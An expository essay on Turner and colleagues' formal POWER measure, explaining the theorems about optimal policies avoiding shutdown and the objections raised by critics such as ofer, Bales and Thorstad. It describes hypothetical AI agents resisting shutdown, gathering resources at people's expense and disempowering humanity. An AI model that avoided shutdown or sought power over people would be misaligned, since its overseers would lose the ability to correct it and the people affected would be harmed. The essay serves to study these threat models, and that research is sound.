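# The objection that Turner's formal POWER is not the power that makes AI dangerous

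## What POWER measures and what the theorems prove

POWER is a mathematical measure of how well placed an agent is to achieve a wide range of goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced it to study whether highly capable AI systems would tend to seek power, and they proved that in certain simplified decision problems most goals favour actions that keep options open. Critics object that POWER is neither what people ordinarily mean by power nor what would make an AI a threat. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent whose goal is to benefit humanity or save the whales might also want to be better placed to achieve it.

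The theorems make precise an older idea, the instrumental convergence thesis of Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, which holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful, such as survival and resources. Sceptics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that people who fear power-seeking AI are projecting human instincts onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) asked how much of the thesis follows from the structure of an agent's environment, without assuming any instincts.

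### A game with five states

The theorems are about Markov decision processes (MDPs), which model choice using states, actions and the probability that each action leads to each next state. Turner's favourite example, from his blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, has five states. From *start*, the agent can move to *candy* or *wait*. From *wait*, it can move to *chocolate* or *hug*. Candy, chocolate and hug are terminal states, so an agent that enters one stays there and collects that state's reward at every step from then on.

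A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents what the agent is meant to maximize. The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future reward counts. At γ = 0.5, reward one step away counts half as much as reward now, and reward two steps away counts a quarter as much. When γ is near 1, the distant future dominates. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the most discounted reward possible under a given reward function, and that maximum is the optimal value of the agent's starting state.

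Suppose the rewards are 0.6 for candy, 0.1 for wait, 0.9 for chocolate and 0.2 for hug. An agent with a low discount rate takes the candy because its immediate reward is higher than that of *wait*. A patient agent, with a high discount rate, accepts one step of low reward at *wait* to get chocolate at every step afterward. With these rewards, the optimal choice switches from candy to *wait* at a discount rate of 0.625.

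### The formula

An optimal value belongs to one reward function. To measure how good a state is for goals in general, Turner and colleagues average over many. For a state s, a discount rate γ and a probability distribution over reward functions R, they define:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over R, of [optimal value of s under R − R(s)]

A state has high POWER if an agent that starts there, and acts optimally for whichever reward function it has, does well on average across those reward functions. The subtraction removes the reward for the agent's current state, which its choices can't change. The factor in front puts the result on a per-step scale, so POWER is a weighted average of future rewards and stays within their range. Without this factor, a steady reward of 1/2 would add up to 5 at γ = 0.9 and to 50 at γ = 0.99, and the total would grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

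In the simplest case of IID reward, where all states' rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, that distribution is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n such draws is n/(n+1) on average. An agent at *candy* has one possible future, so its POWER is 1/2. At *wait* it can choose the better of two terminal states, so its POWER is 2/3. At *start*, as γ approaches 1, the single reward it collects while passing through *wait* becomes negligible compared with later rewards. The agent in effect picks the best of three terminal states, and its POWER approaches 3/4. For a very impatient agent, POWER at *start* is only 2/3, because the agent considers only whether *candy* or *wait* gives more reward on the next step.

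One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Waiting therefore seeks more POWER than taking the candy (2/3 against 1/2), even though both moves lower the agent's POWER from the 3/4 it had at *start*. This definition compares actions and does not imply that the agent has a drive for POWER. The agent maximizes its own reward function, and the average over all the other reward functions does not affect its choice.

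### The case for calling it power

The name is based on the dispositional view of power, which Turner and colleagues take from the philosopher Faridun Sattarov and state as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If optimal value measures how well an agent can achieve one goal, average optimal value measures how well it can achieve a range of them, so the formal definition follows almost directly. The definition also fits everyday judgments. People say that money is power, and money helps with most things a person might want. Nobody thinks of a person in shackles as powerful, and shackles get in the way of most goals.

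Turner adds in his post that the definition helps explain what counts as a resource. Banknotes widen what their owner can do in a city but would do little for someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. On the podcast AXRP he also made a linguistic argument, noting that the French *pouvoir* is both the verb "to be able to" and the noun "power". He granted in the same interview that average optimal value leaves out some nuances of the everyday notion. One gap is that Sattarov, the source Turner quotes, writes of the capacity to bring about "relevant social, political, or moral outcomes", whereas in an MDP any state counts as an outcome.

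POWER also behaves as one would hope a measure of control over the future would. It is highest when the agent can reach every state in one step and stay in any of them. If two states can each be reached from the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. A patient agent, with γ close to 1, therefore loses almost no POWER by making a move it can reverse in one step.

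Turner and colleagues also compare POWER with information-theoretic empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can determine what it observes n steps later. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach in n steps. Empowerment requires a choice of n, and Turner and colleagues give a small environment in which the score depends on whether n is odd or even, so it does not converge as n grows. In another of their examples, two states have equal empowerment at every n, even though only one of them lets the agent choose an earlier and a later outcome independently. POWER is greater at that state for most distributions over reward functions and at every discount rate. They accept that a modified empowerment, computed over whole trajectories, might handle these cases. POWER would still have the simpler advantage of already using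 the rewards and discounting of an MDP.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) treats the two measures as different ways of scoring the set of futures an agent can bring about from a state. Reasonable scores can rank two states in opposite orders only if neither state's set contains the other's. Oberman rejects POWER for a study of how people lose control to an AI adviser, arguing that it needs a distribution over reward functions and that it mixes control with luck, since a state can score well merely because valuable outcomes are nearby.

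POWER does depend on the distribution over reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the distribution puts all the reward on a shutdown state, so shutdown has the highest POWER.

### What "most" means

They get around this by considering every way of reshuffling the rewards among the states. The set of reward functions this produces is called the orbit of the original reward function. For example, a reward function that gives 1 to a single state of the wait game and 0 to the other four has an orbit with five members, one for each state that could get the 1.

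At a discount rate of 1, the agent maximizes its average reward per step over an endless future, so rewards collected along the way don't count. If the reward of 1 is on chocolate or hug, waiting is optimal. If it is on candy, taking the candy is optimal. If it is on *start* or *wait*, every route averages zero and the agent is indifferent. Waiting therefore wins in two cases, candy wins in one, and two are ties. At a rate just below 1, a reward on *wait* would count slightly, making the tally three to one. In the theorems, "most" means at least half of an orbit's members that do not tie, and this must hold for every orbit.

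The claim does hold. If a reward function makes candy strictly better than waiting, swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate gives chocolate the highest reward of the three terminal states, so waiting becomes optimal. The swap turns different candy-favouring functions into different wait-favouring ones, so candy-favouring functions can never be the majority. If all five states have different rewards, the orbit has 120 members, of which 80 favour waiting and 40 favour candy.

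The same reshuffling works on distributions over reward functions. We then compare actions by their optimality probability, the chance that an action is optimal when the reward function is drawn from a given distribution. Under uniform IID reward, waiting has an optimality probability of 1/2 when γ is near 0 and 2/3 when γ is near 1. An IID distribution treats all states alike, so reshuffling leaves it unchanged and the inequality holds without the "most" qualifier. Early versions of the theorems covered only such distributions. The orbit argument extended them to all others, but only for "most" reshufflings, where each reshuffling counts equally, however unlikely a designer would be to choose it.

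### The theorems

Proposition 6.6 compares the POWER of two states, A and B. From a given starting state, each policy produces a tally of how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose that, after swapping the labels of some pairs of states, every tally available from B that is uniquely best for some reward function is also available from A. Then A has at least as much POWER as B for most distributions over reward functions, at every discount rate.

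Turner and colleagues illustrate this with an agent at a junction between two rooms. Each room has two spots the agent can move between. It can stay at either spot in the right-hand room but at only one in the left-hand room, so it can do everything on the right that it can do on the left, and more. Under uniform IID reward, POWER on the right is 2/3. On the left, at the spot where the agent can stay, POWER falls towards 7/12 as γ approaches 1, because the agent can collect the other spot's reward at most every second step.

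Proposition 6.9 carries the reasoning over to actions. If the futures that follow from going right contain a relabelled copy of those that follow from going left, two conclusions hold at every discount rate:

- Going right seeks at least as much POWER for most distributions, provided the agent cannot get back to the junction after going left.
- Going right is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, provided no other action at the junction leads into either room.

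On AXRP, Turner gave the everyday example of a shopper who can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get lost. After insulting the friend, the shopper can still shop in other ways but can no longer use the friend's car.

The copy has to be exact, and even the wait game fails this demanding condition. Candy is one step from *start* and chocolate is two, and no relabelling removes the delay.

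Proposition 6.12 and Theorem 6.13 avoid the difficulty by setting the discount rate to 1, so that delays don't matter and only the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state counts. Suppose one set of these long-run patterns contains a relabelled copy of another, and the remaining patterns that could be uniquely best share no states with either set. Then, by Theorem 6.13, policies that maximize average reward are at least as likely to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one, for most distributions. Proposition 6.12 gives the matching result for POWER, that a state from which the agent can reach more of these patterns has at least as much POWER. In the wait game, chocolate and hug together contain a copy of candy, so both results apply.

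Corollary 6.14 is the special case that matters most for AI. If an agent could remain for ever in a given state, but could also settle in at least one other, then for most reward functions ending up elsewhere is at least as good. If there are two or more alternatives, the opposite tendency is impossible.

### Shutdown and Pac-Man

Models of an agent's task often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and the corollary then applies directly. A robot that prefers not to stay in the middle of a room forever may still cross it, but it cannot leave a terminal state, so it must never enter one if it is to end up anywhere else. For most reward functions, an agent that maximizes average reward therefore avoids shutdown if it can.

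In the standard illustration, Turner and colleagues keep the rules of Pac-Man and discard the score. When a ghost catches the player, the game moves to a terminal "game over" screen that shows the final position. A player who avoids the ghost can still reach thousands of other long-run patterns, including end screens from later levels. If a reward function favours dying now, swapping the reward for the present end screen with the reward for one from, say, level 53 produces a reward function that favours survival. So staying alive is optimal for most reward functions, although hardly any of them resemble the real score.

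The result depends on the agent being able to end up in many different states. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked what would happen if the game showed the same end screen however the player died. Turner replied that agents maximizing average reward would then not necessarily prefer survival. The theorems also assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and a policy that is exactly optimal. Turner and Tadepalli later relaxed the optimality assumption and found similar tendencies in many decision procedures that can be redirected by changing their goal.

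### Three claims that share a word

"Agents tend to seek power" can mean that agents tend to move to states with high POWER, that keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions, or that agents tend to gain control over people. The theorems concern only POWER and optimality, and an action that is optimal for most reward functions does not always lead to states with higher POWER.

Turner at first conflated an action's POWER with its probability of being optimal. Writing as TurnTrout (2019), he corrected this in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* after Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy noticed the mistake. His example is a school-leaver who can go to college, which opens two careers, or to trade school, which opens a third and leaves college available afterwards. Trade school has more POWER because all three careers remain within reach. But if each career is equally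 likely to be the best one, going straight to college is optimal with probability 2/3. An appendix to the paper gives an environment with the same pattern, where the action with the higher POWER (3/4 against 2/3) is optimal with probability only 1/3. POWER and the probability of being optimal do agree at a fork, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The wait game is a fork of this kind, so it is a clear illustration but doesn't show how the two can differ.

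Neither definition includes control over people. An MDP has one agent, and the behaviour of any other people is part of the probabilities of moving from one state to another. Turner and colleagues conjecture, extrapolating from their results, that patient optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but they prove no theorem about this.

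## Does POWER match the ordinary idea of power?

Turner, posting as TurnTrout, called POWER a very good proxy for the intuitive idea of power in *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). He was answering ofer, a LessWrong user who had described several cases in which the two seem to differ. Other readers have added their own. POWER matches the intuitive idea well in some of these cases, and worst when the model describes the world in great detail.

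### Spending options

Rohin Shah, one of the paper's co-authors, imagined a student choosing between college and a gap year. Nearly all careers need a degree, but a few are open only to someone who takes the year off. The gap year gives a patient student more POWER because it keeps every career within reach, yet going straight to college is best for nearly every goal. ofer added that people who wisely pay tuition or get a vaccine do not become less powerful just because they can no longer choose whether to do so. ofer also pointed to an environment in the paper where a patient agent keeps the most POWER by staying in the first state forever.

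Turner replied that whether college raises or lowers POWER depends on the student's time preference. A patient student, with a discount rate near 1, does lose POWER by going to college, because it permanently closes off a few careers. For an impatient student, college raises POWER because it brings more careers within quick reach. Elsewhere he describes two roommates who agree that one will pick today's ice cream shop and the other will decide where they live next year. The first gains POWER in the short term and the second in the long term.

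A small example gives an idea of how far this reply goes. Suppose that college leads to nine careers, that a student who has not enrolled can also go straight into a tenth, that careers are terminal states, and that all rewards are uniform and IID. The enrolled student has a POWER of 9/10 at every discount rate γ. The undecided student's POWER is 2/3 when γ is near 0 and 10/11 when γ is near 1, and it exceeds the enrolled student's only when γ is above about 0.975. Enrolling raises POWER for all but very patient agents, as common sense would suggest. But the paper's results on shutdown assume a discount rate of 1, where enrolling lowers POWER.

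In general, a perfectly patient agent (one with a discount rate of 1) in a world without chance can keep POWER or lose it but never gain it. If the agent can be sure of reaching one state from another, every long-run outcome available from the later state is already available from the earlier one, and the delay does not reduce its value. In ordinary speech, people gain power by earning money or winning office. By Turner's measure, a perfectly patient person who was certain to be able to earn the money already had the POWER before earning it.

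Turner's other reply is that agents gain POWER to use it, much as consumers earn money to spend it. He also suspected that ofer's argument relied on the premise that goal-driven agents should seek power in all situations, which he thinks is false. The comparison with spending fits the tuition example well, since someone who spends money does have less of it, but it fits the vaccine example less well. A vaccinated person loses only the option of staying unvaccinated, which few people value for its own sake, yet IID reward gives unvaccinated states the same weight as any others. ofer concluded that POWER might match the intuitive concept if one averaged over the right, perhaps very complicated, distribution of reward functions.

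### When more POWER is a detour

In a 2019 correction, Turner withdrew the claim that optimal policies always tend to seek power. He explained that some states with high POWER are too far out of the way, so where an agent tends to go depends on where it starts.

The environment in the paper's Appendix B, where the action with more POWER is usually not optimal, shows how this happens. That action gives access to three long-run outcomes, two of which the agent can also reach by the other action. For two-thirds of reward functions, one of those two outcomes is the best, so access to the extra one adds nothing. For the remaining third, the extra outcome adds 1/4 on average, which raises the overall average by 1/12, from 2/3 to 3/4. Turner and colleagues describe this as a difference between a mean and a "median". Optimality probability depends only on how many reward functions gain from the extra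 outcome, whereas POWER also depends on how much they gain.

In a comment on the correction, Shah made the related point that an outcome's contribution to POWER depends both on how often it is optimal and on how much reward it brings when it is. An early version of the paper therefore proved only that if one set of possibilities contributes 2K times as much POWER as another, it is at least K times as likely to be optimal. Turner admitted that this was "a bit tautological", because nobody can work out the contributions without already knowing the probabilities.

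He does not think the detour counts against POWER as a measure of power. Going to trade school first also gives a student more power in the everyday sense, and most students still have no reason to do it. He also found an environment where, on any reasonable definition of power, the option that gives more power is usually not optimal. An agent can enter a terminal state at once or follow a path that leaves it one more choice. Suppose most rewards are fairly high and a few are very low. The terminal state gives a single reward forever, while the path gives a weighted average of several, and a single reward is usually higher than the average. Entering the terminal state at once can therefore be more likely to be optimal, even though it leaves the agent with no choices.

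This defence works because people pass up power when it doesn't serve their aims, and a measure that implied otherwise would fit the everyday idea worse. But it makes POWER less useful for prediction, since knowing that a state has high POWER is not enough to conclude that an agent will go there. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds a similar limit in a more abstract, decision-theoretic framework. It concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may predict little, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

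### The blog that no one reads

ofer's next example concerns how a model describes states. Suppose the student writes about every action in a blog that no one reads, and the modeller includes the blog in the state. Two different histories can then never lead to the same state, so the diagram of states becomes a tree with the same number of branches at every point. Under IID reward, all the states the student could be in at a given time have equal POWER.

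Adding buttons that do nothing can raise an agent's POWER, but nobody would say that it makes the agent more powerful. Under uniform IID reward, an agent at a dead end has a POWER of 1/2, and an agent at a fork that leads to two outcomes has 2/3. If we add two such buttons to the dead end and let the state record which one the agent presses, the single terminal state becomes two, each with its own reward, and the dead end's POWER also rises to 2/3. With three buttons it would be 3/4, higher than the fork's.

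Turner objected that these were "really weird modelling choices" and gave a longer answer in a post, *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*. He argues that once engineers have decided what an agent observes and which actions it can take, the workings of the environment determine the rest of the model. It would therefore be factually wrong to count the screen Pac-Man reaches when the red ghost catches him as "5 googolplex" different states, because the agent doesn't encode the game that way. Turner accepts that if it did, optimal policies would tend to make Pac-Man die immediately, because dying would offer so many endings to choose from.

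Adam Shimi, commenting on the post, thought this only moved the subjective choice to the design of the agent. Pac-Man could be encoded with just three states: the start, the ghost, and living happily ever after. Staying alive would then not seek more POWER than dying. Turner agreed that no encoding is uniquely correct, but said the encodings that matter are the ones people will actually give to the agents they build. He thought it plausible that the choice would make little difference in practice.

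That is a good answer for games and for robots in simple settings. ofer came to accept that POWER under IID reward may match intuition in many grid worlds, and that it should track an agent's ability to influence its environment wherever the agent can lose that ability. Turner's confidence was partly about simple settings too. He said on AXRP that POWER-like averages over uniformly distributed goals should "correlate pretty well" with real-world power, but he was discussing limited environments where the main worry is that an AI will break things rather than take over.

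The remaining disagreement is about realistic worlds. In response to Turner, ofer argued that if a state specifies the position of every atom, different sequences of actions will always leave different traces, without any odd choice by the modeller, and that a security camera in the room would have the same effect as the blog. Turner replied that a camera stops registering an agent's choices once the agent is destroyed, whereas ofer's imaginary log would "supernaturally" go on recording them. ofer answered that the robot could instead be stuck in a small box, unable to affect anything outside. It would be dead for practical purposes, but its movements would still change the positions of atoms. Turner called the camera example interesting, and they did not settle the matter.

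He also pointed out, correctly, that the later theorems do not require IID reward, but that doesn't help with this case. When a tree branches evenly, each branch is a relabelled copy of the others, so among the reshuffled versions of any reward function (its orbit), each branch is favoured equally often. Turner conceded in the same discussion that if reward is IID over states that include an action log, most reward functions no longer favour avoiding shutdown. A reward function that can depend on the log can make any sequence of actions optimal.

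Turner's explanation is that real goals are structured, and that designers are unlikely to choose one at random from all possible preferences over action logs. If reward ignores the log, the original comparisons hold again. In the button example, both records then earn the same reward, and the dead end goes back to 1/2. Anyone who thinks simpler reward functions are more likely can put that assumption into the formula.

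This brings Turner close to ofer's starting point, that POWER matches the ordinary idea of power only if the distribution of reward functions is well chosen. He is right that the formula allows such a distribution. But in a very detailed world, the ranking of states then depends on a judgement about which differences between states matter, and the theorems do not provide that judgement.

### Ability that exists only on paper

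POWER assumes that an agent acts optimally, so it includes options the agent has no realistic way of finding. Turner and colleagues raise this problem in Appendix C. There is a policy under which a person buys a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the person has the power to win the lottery.

Their example is an agent with an astronomically large number of actions, which can move to a state on the left or a state on the right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one outcome and half to another. On the right, one action leads to one outcome, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. Under uniform IID reward, a patient agent has more POWER on the right (3/4) than on the left (2/3). But an agent that learns by trial and error will almost certainly never discover the two rare actions, so in practice it can reach only one outcome on the right, compared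 with two on the left.

To handle such cases, Turner and colleagues define suboptimal POWER, which replaces the optimal policy for each reward function with the best policy the agent knows about. At first the agent acts at random, and its suboptimal POWER at the starting state is 1/2. This rises to 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easily found outcomes. If it learns to reach all five, it rises to 5/6, equal to its ordinary POWER.

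This version is an improvement because it matches the everyday idea that knowledge is power, and because it allows even a perfectly patient agent to become more powerful by learning. But to use it, someone must specify what the agent knows how to do, as well as the agent's situation and the distribution of goals. The paper's main theorems are also about the optimal version, not this one.

Edouard Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, later calculated ordinary POWER in grid worlds. In a maze, an agent with a discount rate of 0.01 had the most POWER at junctions, less in corridors and least at dead ends. At a discount rate of 0.99, POWER was concentrated in a few cells near the centre of the maze, which are close to everything else. These results fit intuition well, but the setting is favourable because a state is just a position, which the agent can reach by many routes.

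A reader of Harris's post asked whether babies would have more power than adults under this definition, since life is finite and every decision rules something out. Harris agreed with the reasoning and proposed testing it with an agent that dies after a fixed number of turns. Suboptimal POWER is a partial answer, because a baby does not yet know how to carry out most of the plans open to it.

The same reader described a paperclip maximizer, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, built so that it is extremely bad at pursuing any other goal. If it were far better than humans at making paperclips, people would still call it powerful. Harris replied that such a system would first build up POWER, perhaps by turning the Earth into a vast computer that would be useful for many goals, and then use it all up making paperclips. But Harris was describing a machine that could have used the computer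 for other goals, which the reader had ruled out. The mismatch is worse for suboptimal POWER, because it is averaged over many goals, and a machine that is hopeless at all but one of them scores badly however much it can do in pursuit of that one.

### Two proposals for repair

John Wentworth, who reviewed Turner's original post, thought its notion of power "basically-correct" for explaining instrumental convergence, but he objected to its use of MDPs, which treat the state of the whole world as a single object without parts. Any action that changes something moves the agent to an entirely new state, and the model doesn't represent what the old and new states have in common. This makes it hard to define a resource or to describe several agents competing for the same one.

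Wentworth would prefer a network of variables that affect one another, some of them under an agent's control. In a real-time strategy game, for example, players can create and destroy units and buildings, but over long periods each player's resources matter most. Players with long-term aims will compete for those resources, whatever else they want. More generally, he suggests that only a handful of the things an agent can control nearby make a difference far away, and that this produces instrumental convergence. Such a model could explain why the unread blog gives the student no power, since hardly anything else depends on it. Turner agreed with the review, although he liked that POWER needs only the environment's dynamics and no division of states into features. Wentworth expected the two approaches to agree in the end, but his proposal was an intuition and not yet a theory.

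The LessWrong user jacek found the case for defining power as average optimal value quite convincing, but not the use of orbits to avoid choosing a distribution over reward functions. Counting over orbits compares each distribution only with its own rearrangements, and these ignore the structure of the environment. jacek argued that "most distributions", in ordinary usage, should mean more than half of them under some broad, uninformative prior over all distributions.

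Such a prior is hard to find because the space of distributions has infinitely many dimensions and no uniform measure exists on it. jacek proved that a prior can assign a probability to the set of distributions that give one state at least as much POWER as another, so the question at least makes mathematical sense. jacek then tried two priors. One included only distributions that put all their weight on a single reward function. The other, a Dirichlet process, included only discrete distributions, and its average answer was the same as the one from uniform reward. jacek judged both unsuccessful, but hoped that a better understanding of how reward functions relate to one another in an MDP would lead to a more suitable prior.

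## Does keeping options open mean gaining power over people?

Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, separates two meanings of "power". Power-to is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and one person can gain it without anyone else losing any. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer and becomes rich can do many things that were out of reach before, and so can the patients who recover. Power-over is the capacity to make others do what they would not otherwise do, and someone who gains it illegitimately takes something from them.

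POWER is a kind of power-to, since it measures how well an agent can achieve its own goals. The argument for AI risk needs power over others. Thorstad sets out a leading version, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as six claims about the years up to 2070:

- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that act as agents.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
- Building aligned systems, whose goals fit what people want, will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
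- Some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
- This problem will grow into the full disempowerment of humanity.
- That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

The fourth claim is explicitly about power over humans, but Carlsmith defines power as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives, which Bales classes as power-to. Bales shows that the following argument is invalid: AI systems will gain power, and whoever gains power takes it from someone else, so people will lose power. It is invalid because "power" means power-to in the first step and power-over in the second.

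Even power over people does not necessarily harm them. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. Bales therefore distinguishes three forms of human disempowerment. In domination, AI systems exercise illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the capacity to build good lives, for instance because they can no longer get food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, humanity loses its influence over the course of civilisation. Thorstad notes that POWER does not correspond to any of the three.

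### Turner's caveats and the resource conjecture

Turner did not claim to have proved the missing step. In *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, he warns that his results "don't prove that POWER-seeking is bad for other agents in the environment". In the paper, Turner and colleagues admit that they have no formal account of whether seeking POWER usually takes power away from others, or of when and why it would.

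Turner and his coauthors conjecture that patient agents would gather resources at others' expense. They extrapolate from their result on shutdown, reasoning that if an agent that maximizes average reward would usually stop its designers from deactivating it, it would probably secure resources as well. This adds two unproved steps, one from avoiding shutdown to collecting resources and another from collecting resources to leaving others with less. The second step sometimes fails. Bales observes that a new mining technology can increase everyone's supply of a resource, although theft or a rush for a limited stock does deprive others.

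Turner's post also argues more directly that an agent's best path is unlikely to run through the "relatively smaller part of future" in which it cooperates with humans. He says that the theorems translate this hunch into mathematics, but they do so only in part. If the cooperative outcomes are the smaller set, and the other conditions hold, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour the larger set, but they do not show that the cooperative set is smaller.

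In the comments, a reader asked whether a powerful optimizer would actively make things worse for everyone else. The reader argued that if nobody is trying to control the ratio of bicycles on the moon to flying horses, a machine that makes paperclips is as likely to raise it as to lower it. Turner agreed, and claimed only that other people would generally find it harder to get what they want. He therefore had in mind a loss of ability, which is closest to Bales's incapacitation.

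### A reassuring reading of the same theorems

Matt MacDermott, another commenter on the post, pointed out that the results could also be made to sound like good news, because if keeping options open tends to be optimal, then agents should tend not to make irreversible changes. He did not think this framing was better than Turner's, but he suspected that many readers would have found the same mathematics reassuring if it had been presented this way. He concluded that results so open to interpretation should not change people's views too much.

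Turner replied with a branching tree in which only the end points carry reward. At each fork, most reward functions favour the branch with more end points, but every policy finishes at a single end point, with no options left. MacDermott answered that irreversible decisions are unavoidable in such a tree. He suggested letting the agent travel in both directions along exactly one branch, and allowing reward anywhere in the tree. He expected more reward functions to favour the reversible branch than any other, though not necessarily a majority of them.

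An example in the paper fits his reading. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because breaking it would reduce the robot's options. In a later discussion, Turner stressed the word "immediately" and accepted that agents might tend to break the vase eventually, depending on the balance of final states.

Suppose the robot can put the room permanently in any of 100 arrangements, 10 with the vase whole and 90 with it broken. Under uniform IID reward and a discount rate of 1, the robot eventually breaks the vase for 90% of reward functions, though it loses nothing by keeping the vase whole until then. MacDermott is right about the agent's early moves, and Turner is right that it will give up its options in the end. An agent that leaves people alone for now to keep its options open might still settle on an outcome without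 them. How often this happens depends on how many of the lasting outcomes include people.

### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the same kind of counting to reach a harmless result. In one of the paper's environments, an agent chooses between two rooms and shutdown. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland, each standing for a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorems then imply that, for most distributions over reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as entering either room.

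A simplified example, not Thorstad's own, shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose an agent can end up in one of 100 harmless terminal states, one of two states in a room, or a single shutdown state. Under uniform IID reward and a discount rate of 1, each of these 103 states is equally likely to be the best. The agent therefore chooses a harmless state for about 97% of reward functions, the room for about 2%, and shutdown for about 1%. It almost always avoids shutdown, as the theorems predict, without threatening anyone.

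Thorstad argues that this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then designers can remove the threat by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and would value them similarly. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to this second answer, but he thinks it gives up the style of argument that made shutdown look unlikely. If an agent treats a vast network much like a single state, then the fact that shutdown is a single state is little evidence that the agent will avoid it.

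A defender could accept that agents would enter Dreamland in this example but deny that this helps in practice, because the real world offers far more than two outcomes. If the room had 10,000 lasting states, the 100 harmless states would be best under only about 1% of reward functions. Designers could make Dreamland bigger, since a computer can be in an immense number of states. But an agent outside Dreamland could build such a computer too, and could combine each of the computer's states with many arrangements of the rest of the world.

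A defender could also merge the states that goals rarely distinguish before counting them. If the 100 sheep-counting states become one, the room is optimal for half of reward functions, and Dreamland and shutdown are optimal for a quarter each. But the same rule applies to the room. If goals rarely distinguish its two states either, the room, Dreamland and shutdown get a third each. To put the room ahead, the defender must argue that the goals of real AI systems usually concern differences in the outside world, such as how many factories there are, and seldom concern internal states. That is plausible and resolves the dilemma, but it is a substantive assumption about goals, and it still doesn't show that the favoured outcomes in the outside world are bad for people.

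### When people are in the way

The case for a link to harm is stronger when it starts from what people own and can do. Bales describes two reasons for an AI system to want power over humans, even if it values only power-to. It could direct their labour towards its own goals, and it could prevent them from switching it off or building a rival. People also hold land, money, factories and natural resources that an agent could use for many purposes, and some of these are in limited supply. The shutdown results lend some support to this case, because if most reward functions make shutdown worth avoiding, a person who can switch the agent off is an obstacle to most goals.

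Bales assumes throughout that the systems do not care about human flourishing. Among his other conditions, their capabilities would have to fall within what he calls a Goldilocks zone. A weak system cannot take control of people, while a very strong one has little use for their labour and little to fear from them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* finds the convergence claim most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, but on Bales's account these agents may have the least reason to control anyone. They could still be dangerous because, as Bales notes, they might change the world dramatically and would have less reason to avoid harming people who were of no use to them.

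Another condition is that force works better than trade. Countries often trade for the benefits of each other's labour rather than fight for them, because war damages even the winner. An AI system that attacked people would risk retaliation, perhaps with the help of other AI systems. The scope of the system's goals matters too. A system that has to give advice on one stock trade within the next minute has little use for control over civilisation, but a system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, by any method and with no time limit, might find that control very useful.

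### POWER with more than one agent

These arguments are informal, and the original definition of POWER cannot be used to test them because an MDP has only one agent. Jacob Stavrianos and Turner proposed a version for games. In their version, a player's POWER is the best payoff the player could get while everyone else's strategies stay fixed, averaged over the goals the player might have.

Turner at first expected that in constant-sum games, where the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, the players' POWER would add up to that total as well. It can add up to more, but it equals the total when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing strategy alone. For example, in a game where two players each show heads or tails, one wins a point if the coins match and the other wins it if they differ. If both always show heads, each could get the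 point given what the other is doing, so their POWER adds up to 2. If both choose at random, each can expect half a point whatever they do, so their POWER adds up to 1.

In a constant-sum game at equilibrium, one player can have more POWER only if another has less. The single-agent theorems do not establish this link between one agent's POWER and loss to others. But the link holds because the players' interests in a constant-sum game are already opposed, and the theorem gives no reason to think that people and AI systems are in such a game.

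Harris also used grid worlds to examine whether agents whose goals are merely unrelated could come into conflict. Two agents, representing a human and an AI, move around a three-by-three grid, which gives 81 combinations of positions. The human first learns the best policy for each of many reward functions while the AI moves at random. The human's policies then stay fixed while the AI learns its best response to them, which reflects the assumption that AI systems learn much faster than people. The human's POWER is how well its fixed policies do, on average, once the AI acts on what it has learned.

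When the human and the AI always had identical reward functions, they had identical POWER in every state. The human had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were swapped (0.914), because the AI could make better use of the freedom to move. When the reward functions were independent, the human had less POWER in states that gave the AI more options, and the correlation between the two agents' POWER was about −0.5. This correlation rose to zero only when the correlation between their rewards reached about 0.2. Harris calls this pattern instrumental misalignment by default. On a larger grid, forbidding the agents to occupy the same cell made the effect stronger.

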